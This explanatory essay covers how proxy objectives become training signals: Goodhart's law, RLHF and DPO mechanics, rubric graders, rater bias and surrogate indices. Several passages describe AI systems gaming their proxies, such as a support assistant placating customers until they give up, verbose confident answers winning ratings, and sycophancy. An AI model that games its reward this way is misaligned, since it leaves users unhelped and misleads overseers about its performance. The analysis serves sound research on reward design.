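# Proxy objectives and aggregate metrics as training signals: what trained AI systems come to optimise

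## What is a proxy objective, and why are AI systems trained on them?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of a goal they cannot measure directly. Schools use test scores to judge whether pupils are learning, and governments use gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, to judge whether citizens live well. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI developers rely on it heavily because they do not write rules for how a modern system should behave. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training such systems, the system produces an answer or an action, something scores the result, and the training software adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process cannot directly use a goal that nobody can score, so developers need a measurable proxy for it.

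Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer customers' support requests. It wants the customers' problems solved but has no way to measure this, so it uses two scores. Paid raters read transcripts and score the replies for quality, and the support software records the share of tickets (individual customer requests) that are closed.

Suppose a customer writes that a refund has not arrived, and the payment failed because their card had expired. If the assistant replies politely and clearly that refunds take up to ten working days, the customer goes away, the ticket closes and a rater who reads the exchange finds nothing wrong. Both scores are high, but no refund is on its way. If the assistant instead spots the failed payment, says so rather bluntly and hands the case to the accounts department, the customer gets the money, but the ticket stays open for a week and the rater marks the reply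 down for its tone. The rater sees only the transcript, and the closure figure contains even less information.

Commercial systems work in much the same way. The software company Intercom charges businesses that use its support assistant, Fin, $0.99 per "outcome", usually a resolved conversation. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a conversation counts as resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Twenty-four hours of silence after Fin's last answer is enough. Intercom says openly that it also counts and bills for conversations that frustrated customers abandon, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. It cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. In a forum post, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a Fin user objected that silence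 is not a very safe sign of a solved problem, and that even a customer who confirms a fix may later find that it did not work. The user asked Intercom to report how many people open a new conversation soon afterwards.

VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had also used resolutions in training, building reinforcement learning systems "grounded in real resolution outcomes" for its own support model, Apex. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* cites, as evidence of the model's quality, a large gaming client whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Apex may well have solved more problems, and Intercom also reports that it invents fewer facts. But the resolution rate would also rise if more customers gave up without complaining, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether more problems were solved.

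### From the goal to the behaviour

The intended goal is what the people training a system want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, the goal is to solve customers' problems. A proxy is a measurable quantity they use in place of the goal, such as the raters' marks or the share of closed tickets. The grader is whatever assigns the score, which can be a person, a test, a statistic or another model. The reward is the score the grader gives to one output, or to one whole episode such as a finished conversation. "Training signal" is a wider term for any numbers or labels used in training to make some behaviours more likely and others less. The policy is the trained system seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation.

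OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers who adapt the company's models, describes how these parts work together. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, a grader gives each response a numeric reward, and the software updates the model using those rewards. If four draft replies to the refund message earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the update makes replies like the 0.9 one more probable and replies like the 0.2 one less so. OpenAI warns that a model which never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way. The intended goal influences training only because somebody had it in mind when choosing the grader.

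A goal therefore reaches a trained system through a chain:

intended goal → measurement → reward → learned behaviour → what the system tracks inside

A system "tracks" whatever its internal computation detects in a situation and uses to produce its replies. The chain can break in two places.

One gap between goal and proxy can arise when the goal is turned into a measurement. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper by Neth, treats the goal as a function of several features of the world and concentrates on proxies that depend on only some of them. The raters' marks fit this description, because the transcript shows tone, clarity and apparent accuracy but not the state of the customer's bank account. A proxy can also include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly, as when a scoring sheet gives politeness and correctness equal weight because nobody knows the right weights.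 Or it can measure something that nobody values for its own sake but that usually accompanies the goal, such as ticket closure. Even tasks with a single right answer can have imperfect proxies. OpenAI advises developers to make tasks hard to guess, since a lucky guess can earn the reward meant for sound reasoning.

The other weak point lies between the reward and what the system learns. Suppose the company somehow had a perfect grader. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training would still not produce a system that fully satisfies the objective, and they use a standard result from statistical learning theory to show why. Let *L* be the average error a system makes across all the situations it will meet in use, *f\** the best possible system, and *f̂* the one that training delivers. Then:

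*L*(*f̂*) − *L*(*f\**) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a model of limited size cannot represent every possible rule. Estimation error arises because training uses a finite sample of situations. Optimisation error arises because the training procedure does not reach the best rule it could have found.

Estimation error deserves the most attention, because many different rules usually fit a finite sample. Maier and colleagues mention image models that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs and can fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. The labels were correct, but the models had associated foliage with insects. Similarly, if every long message in the support assistant's training data happened to describe a complicated case, the assistant might learn to hand long messages to a human and handle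 short ones itself, even when the case is complicated.

Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on how far anyone should optimise general-purpose AI systems. The error formula alone does not justify this limit, because it shows that some gap will remain without estimating its size, and they accept that a model may behave roughly as intended in many situations. Their argument also depends on further results about what strong optimisation does to a flawed proxy.

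If the measurement misses the goal, the score can stay high while customers go unhelped, and more training on the same score will not expose the problem. A system that has learned something other than the measurement may score lower when conditions change, but what it learned is not necessarily bad. An assistant trained on ticket closure could learn to track whether the problem is solved, because solving problems was what usually closed tickets during training. Its replies may not show this, because an assistant that tracks solved problems will answer just like one that tracks whether the customer is about to stop writing, as long as the two go together.

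### Where the idea comes from

Social scientists worried about targets and measurements long before modern AI systems. The usual sources are three texts from the 1970s, which make different claims.

In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. Each country usually chose the monetary aggregate (a way of counting the money in circulation) that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England during this period, acknowledged in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and high inflation would have caused some disturbance anyway. But the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever aggregate a country had made its target.

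Goodhart's Law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart presented the idea at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first to refer to "Goodhart's Law". Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984) was mostly about Britain's troubles after a change of monetary policy in 1971, and the law was an aside. Goodhart later described it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The later account explains that people change their behaviour to meet a target, and that the authorities who set the target may let manipulation pass because they also want to report success.

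The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a broader conclusion independently, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says he arguably reached it earlier. Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test. Campbell still thought tests might well be valuable indicators where teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence.

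In his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr argued that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their research. This can happen without a statistical relationship breaking down or anyone cheating, because people do what the organisation rewards. A company that rewards closed tickets but hopes for solved problems is in the same position. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward structure that looks foolish from outside may be a sensible way to do so.

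Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audit in British universities. Strathern was writing about how an upper-second-class examination result distinguishes students less as more people come to expect it. As a general law, Strathern's wording is stronger than Goodhart's, which said that regularities *tend* to collapse under pressure and so allowed that some measures could remain reliable.

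### Why people use proxies all the same

The most obvious reason is cost. Intercom says Fin resolves almost two million customer issues a week. To find out how many of those problems were really solved, someone would have to contact the customers days or weeks later, and some would not answer or would not know. Recording that a ticket has closed costs next to nothing, and a rater can read a transcript in minutes. Proxies also give faster feedback. Training consists of many small updates that each need a score, so a verdict that arrives a month after the conversation is of little use for the next update.

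A proxy may also be the only option. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who wants to steer a system towards a goal but knows too little to act on the goal itself, and so has to act on a metric. The company with the support assistant has the same problem. Even with unlimited money, it could not write a formula for "solved" that covers every request.

Proxies often work. In the simplest model that Manheim and Garrabrant consider, the measurement equals the goal plus random error. Picking the highest scorers then yields less of the goal than their scores suggest, but more than picking at random. Errors in real measurements are rarely this simple, and optimising a proxy hard enough can do harm.

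Even a very crude proxy can leave people better off, as a small example from Neth shows. Suppose that what matters is the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and that limited resources allow only non-negative values where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The best attainable total is about 6.6, with equal amounts of each. If only happiness is measurable and someone maximises it, all the resources go there, giving *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4, but a loss of almost a third for someone who started with 3 of each, a total of 6. Similarly, a company whose support service is very poor could gain from training on ticket closures, even though the same training would damage a good service.

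## How do the judgements of human raters become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on scores derived from people's judgements. Training needs scores for far more outputs than people can look at, so developers collect a limited number of judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score the other outputs.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work for modern neural networks. Earlier researchers had also trained systems on human ratings, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train game-playing programs and simulated robots without writing a formula for success. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which behaviour was better. They asked for comparisons because people found it much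 easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 judgements of their own, which they collected in under an hour.

### From a comparison to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and their pipeline became standard. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, which produced the starting policy.

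The feedback stage begins by sampling replies from the model. Suppose the support assistant produces two replies to the customer waiting for a refund, the polite promise (A) and the blunt report of the failed payment (B). A rater reads both and picks one. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by asking contractors to rank four to nine outputs at once, since a ranking of nine outputs provides 36 pairwise comparisons. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

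Next, developers fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, *r*. To connect these numbers with raters' choices, they usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% probability that a rater prefers A. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, it implies a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90% prefer A, the gap is about 2.2. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

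Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the sum of −ln P over all pairs, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. A choice that the model gave a probability of 70% adds 0.36 to the sum, and one that it gave 30% adds 1.20. Developers can then use the reward model to score replies that nobody has rated.

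The rewards have no absolute meaning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward would leave every predicted choice unchanged. The gap of 0.85 also reflects how many raters preferred A, not how strongly they felt, so the 30% who chose B may have thought A was very bad.

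In the last step, developers train the policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model as the grader. The reward model is imperfect, so developers subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, π₀. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a reply, and E is the average over prompts and the replies that π gives. KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, and β sets the size of the penalty.

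Suppose A and B are the only possible replies and the starting policy gives each half the time. With β = 1, the best policy under this formula gives reply A 70% of the time, which happens to match the split among the raters. With β = 0.1, it gives reply A more than 99.9% of the time. When the penalty is weak, a moderate majority or a moderate bias among the raters can therefore lead the policy to give the same reply almost every time.

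When OpenAI used the method to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), contractors preferred its outputs to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that needs no separate reward model. DPO defines a reply's reward as β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), which grows as training makes the reply more probable. It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to these rewards, so one round of training on the comparisons adjusts the policy directly.

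Developers also repeat the cycle as the model changes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Old judgements quickly became less useful. One reward model matched about 73% of annotators' choices in the newest batch it had trained on, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. On later batches from annotators' own chats with the characters, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

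Christiano and colleagues had already run into this problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start. A program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

### Where the judgements come from

Paid annotators usually see little besides text. At Meta, they saw a description of the character, the conversation so far and the latest reply or replies. They ranked alternatives, answered set questions about quality and sometimes rewrote bad replies. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts and might misjudge what the real users wanted. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the time needed to judge longer clips grew roughly in proportion to their length, so employers who want careful judgements of long outputs have to pay for more hours.

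Users know what they wanted, and they can take as long as they like to react to an answer. But they rarely react, and when they do, it is often before they know whether the answer worked. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people gave to Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of its messages received one. They argue that annotators who follow company guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities, so companies should learn from users directly.

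They had some evidence that the reactions were worth predicting. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of hearts a person gave on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of that person still using the chatbot in the second week. When the team added the new reward to its existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a small weight and by 28% with a larger one. Helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. The 28% rise is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it may seem, because the team was training for the same reactions it counted. People often used hearts to close a conversation warmly and seldom gave them to refusals, even when refusing was right.

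Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, were more sceptical of user feedback. They found that people often withheld a thumbs-up from a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed. A reward model trained on these reactions therefore scored long answers above questions. That preference would be bad for the support assistant, which may need to ask which card the customer used. People also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team judged models of user reactions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and used them only to help select good replies for the policy to imitate. Annotators' comparisons remained the main source of reward.

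A thumbs-up also differs from a comparison in that it applies to a single reply. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Like DPO, the method measures how much more probable training has made a reply, using ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)). The reference point is an average of this figure over the policy's possible replies. Training pushes replies labelled good above the reference point and replies labelled bad below it, and an S-shaped curve limits the influence of any one example.

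On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even when the researchers just split each comparison into one good and one bad example. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Developers can therefore learn a good deal from single labels. But the choice of method does not solve the problem Nie and colleagues found with when and why people press the button.

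AI graders now do much of the work that annotators did in 2017. For questions with a short, checkable answer, developers can simply test whether the model's answer matches the correct one, as *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) explains. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. A language model receives the request, the reply and the rubric, and marks each criterion as passed or failed. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the reward is the share of criteria that the reply passes:

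reward = criteria passed / total number of criteria

A rubric for the refund message might require a correct account of the payment, a clear next step, a polite tone and a length under 150 words. If the four criteria have equal weight, a reply that fails only on tone scores 0.75, the same as one that fails only on the account of the payment. The AI grader might also pass a false account of the payment because, like a human rater, it can't check with the customer's bank.

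AI graders are appealing largely because they are cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each. The AI grading cost about $12 for 50 training steps, or roughly a tenth of a cent per reply. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human judgements of very short clips would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. At the lower price, an AI grader can check every reply during training, so there is less need for a reward model that predicts what human raters would have chosen.

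In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), training with rubric checklists clearly outperformed training with overall marks on a fixed scale. But in the *Autorubric* run, the largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

The training signal also depends on who or what writes the criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that rubrics often leave out important qualities, mix several together or count nearly the same one twice, and that some reward the opposite of what they should. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that when developers derive criteria from replies that people chose or rejected, the criteria can inherit quirks of those choices.

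### What is lost when many raters become one number

Raters often disagree. The contractors who trained OpenAI's model agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random answers. In an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, with the low end for the least proficient raters and the hardest pairs. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

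Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and collecting more judgements can average it out. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers in their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Nie and colleagues tested the effect of disagreement by giving each pair of replies to three annotators. Training on one randomly chosen label per pair raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed. Measured against single labels, including those for disputed pairs, accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 60.2%.

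But raters also disagree because they want different things, and more data will not remove that disagreement. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on such raters' answers, without information about who gave which answer, ranks the alternatives by Borda count if data is unlimited and every pair is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each alternative by how often people prefer it to the others.

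Suppose raters compare three replies to a support request: a one-line answer (A), a short explanation (B) and a full page (C). Sixty per cent rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each cell in the table gives the share of raters who prefer the reply in that row to the reply in that column.

| Reply | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
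| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues divide each total by the number of alternatives, which doesn't change the order. B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But if the developers had sampled only A and B, without C, A would have won. The ranking that a policy learns from can therefore depend on whether the sample includes replies that no rater would choose.

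Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the 60% who prefer A falsely ranked B last (A, C, B), the scores would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win.

Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most comparisons therefore favour answers that leave out the grant, and the chatbot learns to mention it less. A poorer student may then miss the chance to study, while the majority only avoid a little reading.

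If disagreement followed the same pattern for every alternative, the learned ranking would match the ranking by average benefit. But in general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Recovering it would require other information, such as how much each answer mattered to the rater.

Raters can differ in their instructions as well as their tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of comparisons in which some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, one trained on the harmlessness judgements did so in 3.7%, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%. The combined model was trained without information about which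 instructions each rater had followed, so it blended two aims that conflict on these prompts.

### Biases that raters share

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. If every rater of the support assistant marks down a blunt tone, they will agree, and the reward model will predict their choices accurately. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors who had supplied the training data, and almost as many, 69.6%, of those made by contractors who had not. Developers want reward models to work for new raters, but a reward model that had learned a bias shared by both groups would also predict the new raters' choices well.

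Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes models that learn to write verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Nie and colleagues filtered their comparisons for differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model would not rely on these features.

A policy can also pick up quirks of style from the conversation itself, rather than from the raters or the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis in the policy's replies still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages.

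Raters also tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. Sharma and colleagues found this in an analysis of existing preference data, cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). This preference is one possible source of sycophancy in trained models.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for another bias, which would come from the raters' own condition while they work. Some data workers spend long shifts on violent or distressing material, with low pay and little support. The researchers suggest that people under this strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over replies that move on to practical help.

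A bias that raters share could get into the reward. Suppose that raters give 20% of their judgements under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. If they would otherwise choose it 50% of the time, they now choose it 53% of the time overall. In the Bradley-Terry formula this creates a reward gap of about 0.12, roughly a seventh of the gap that a 70% majority produces. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the bias, because their errors would favour the same reply.

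This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has shown that psychological strain changed the raters' comparisons behind any particular model, and the evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. Auditors would collect at least five responses to each prompt from every model and measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how often it suggests a next step. If strain had shaped the training data, the comforting pattern should be strong on the distressing prompts and weak on the neutral ones.

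A company could produce the same pattern on purpose, by training its model to be especially warm towards people in distress. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need either a controlled experiment on raters or records of what individual raters saw and chose over time, which companies do not publish.

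## How do economic and social indicators become a training signal?

An aggregate indicator is a figure that summarises many people or events, such as a company's sales or the share of its customers who renew their subscriptions. Indicators can reflect things that raters never see. For example, a customer whose refund never arrived may cancel, which lowers the renewal rate.

Training needs a score for each decision, but an indicator gives one figure for thousands of them. Suppose a customer-support assistant handles 200,000 conversations in a quarter and the renewal rate falls from 90% to 89%. Some of its replies may have driven customers away, but so may a price rise or a new competitor. If the developers gave every conversation in that quarter the same reward, good and bad replies would score equally and training would not favour either.

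Developers have four main ways to turn an indicator into a training signal. They can reward a single event that counts towards the total, such as a sale. They can train a model to predict a recorded quantity that stands in for what they care about. They can compare versions of a system and keep the one with the better figures. Or they can simulate a market or an economy and calculate the indicator at every step.

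### Rewarding single events

Clicks and sales are easy to count and to link to a particular decision. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) used clicks to train AdLlama, a language model that suggests new wordings for advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook had often run several texts with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and, in each pair, labelled the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as preferred. They then trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as if a rater had chosen the preferred text.

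The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, plus a length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those given AdLlama got a 6.7% higher click-through rate than those given a model trained only to imitate selected ads.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers usually want purchases more than clicks, but they found purchases too rare, and therefore too noisy, to use. In a made-up example, two ads get 100,000 views each, and one gets 2,000 clicks while the other gets 2,200. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 65 clicks, so the second ad is very probably better at attracting them. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, the ads produce 40 and 44 purchases. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 9, so a gap of 4 is almost no evidence about which ad is better.

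Other developers have still included purchases in the reward. *RELATE* (2026) describes a model for writing ads whose reward combines the quality and diversity of the texts with their conversion rate, the share of people who go on to buy or sign up. *SalesLoop* (2026) applies a similar idea to ranking sales leads, which are potential customers for sales staff to contact. Its reward depends on which leads convert, how high the model had ranked them and how quickly they converted.

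*SalesLoop* was a response to models that got better at predicting past conversions without improving business results. Those results also depended on how well a limited number of staff followed up the leads. A sale can be a misleading score for the model's decision because a good salesperson may make the sale despite a bad ranking. Intercom's training on resolved conversations has the same problem, since a customer may solve the issue without the assistant's help.

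### Predicting a stand-in

When nobody records what developers care about, they may instead train a model to predict something that organisations do record. The training signal is then a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial system that was widely used by American hospitals and insurers to find patients with complex health needs. Those patients could get extra help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The system took a year of a patient's insurance claims, without information about race, and predicted the patient's total medical costs in the following year. It used cost as a proxy for need, which was reasonable because sicker people cost more on average and insurers already have the bills.

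The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

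The system predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias.

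A simulation of the effect on admissions replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When the label was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, they made up 26.7%. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

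The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new label combining predicted costs and predicted health, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. HealthExec reported that retraining on a combination of the two reduced the bias by 84%.

### Choosing between whole versions

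A company can also test whole versions of a product instead of scoring single decisions. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results. If the groups are large enough, price rises and new competitors affect both about equally, so a clear difference in results comes from the version. The company usually keeps the version with better results and tests the next change against it.

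Engineers propose changes and keep those that raise the indicator, which is a form of selection even if no training software uses the result. Each test provides very little information, because it only settles which of two versions to keep, but large companies run a great many. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the experience of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. The same methods apply to chatbots, where the change may be to the language model or its standing instructions. When deciding which changes to keep, managers also weigh costs and benefits that the figures leave out.

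Most tests last between three days and three months, although companies care about results over quarters or years. The experts generally thought that changes that help in the short run rarely do harm in the long run. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months.

Two months is still short, though, and companies run few longer experiments. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and they list exceptions, especially for changes to content quality. Facebook, for example, removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from its ranking formula for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after one month, but less active after two years.

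### The surrogate index

Economists have a method for estimating long-term effects from short experiments. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes, or surrogates, into a prediction of the long-term one. They need two sets of data. An experiment shows how a change affects the short-term outcomes, and older records show how those outcomes relate to the long-term one. The index is the average long-term outcome *Y* for people in the older records with short-term outcomes *s* and background characteristics *x*:

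index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

In the simplest, linear case with two short-term outcomes, the estimated long-term effect is

γ₁ · Δ₁ + γ₂ · Δ₂

Each Δ is the change in a short-term outcome during the experiment, and each γ is that outcome's weight in predicting the long-term outcome in the older records.

Suppose the support company wants to know how a new version of its assistant will affect renewals a year from now. It measures whether tickets close within a week and whether customers write again within a month. In its records, the renewal rate is 10 percentage points higher among customers whose tickets closed within a week, and 20 points lower among those who wrote again within a month. Version 1 is better at spotting failed payments. The company then trains version 2 using the index built from these two measures as the reward, which is possible because the index gives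 each customer a score.

| | Weight | Change with version 1 | Change with version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket closes within a week | +0.10 | +10 points | +20 points |
| Customer writes again within a month | −0.20 | −5 points | −15 points |
| Predicted change in renewals | | +2 points | +5 points |

For version 1, the calculation is 0.10 × 10 + (−0.20) × (−5) = 2 points. The company gets this estimate after a month instead of a year.

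The estimate is valid under three assumptions. First, assignment to the two versions must be as good as random after adjusting for background characteristics. Second, the short-term outcomes must predict the long-term outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the older records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Third, among people with the same background and short-term outcomes, knowing which version they had must not help predict the long-term outcome. This is the surrogacy assumption, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, and it requires the version to affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones.

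Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, with weights from three other Californian sites, gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect in those six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's effect faded.

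That result is impressive, but the comparability assumption failed a statistical test even in this case. The estimate also depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Nobody had designed the programme to score well on the index.

Suppose, for example, that version 2 of the assistant raises closures and reduces repeat messages partly by making vague promises until customers give up. If 15% of customers now give up with their problem unsolved, and they are 40 points less likely to renew than the index predicts, renewals end up 6 points below the prediction. The predicted gain of 5 points becomes a loss of 1 point. Surrogacy no longer holds, because the unsolved problems affect renewals without changing either short-term outcome in the expected direction.

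Optimisation makes this kind of failure more likely because the weights come from records made before anyone trained on the index. In those records, customers mostly went quiet because the assistant had solved their problem. Training favours any reply that makes customers go quiet, and discouraging a customer may be easier than tracing a payment. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases well when the ads are informative, but they are a poor guide to clickbait's effect on purchases. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error, since a misleading ad is less likely to increase both.

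One expert at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop called the same danger "metric gaming". A company might notice in past experiments that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60 days, and start sending users a notification every 7 days. Activity at 7 days would then rise because of the notifications, which had played no part in the past relationship. A permanent change, such as a newly trained model, also keeps affecting users after the short-term measurements end, which violates the classical surrogacy assumption.

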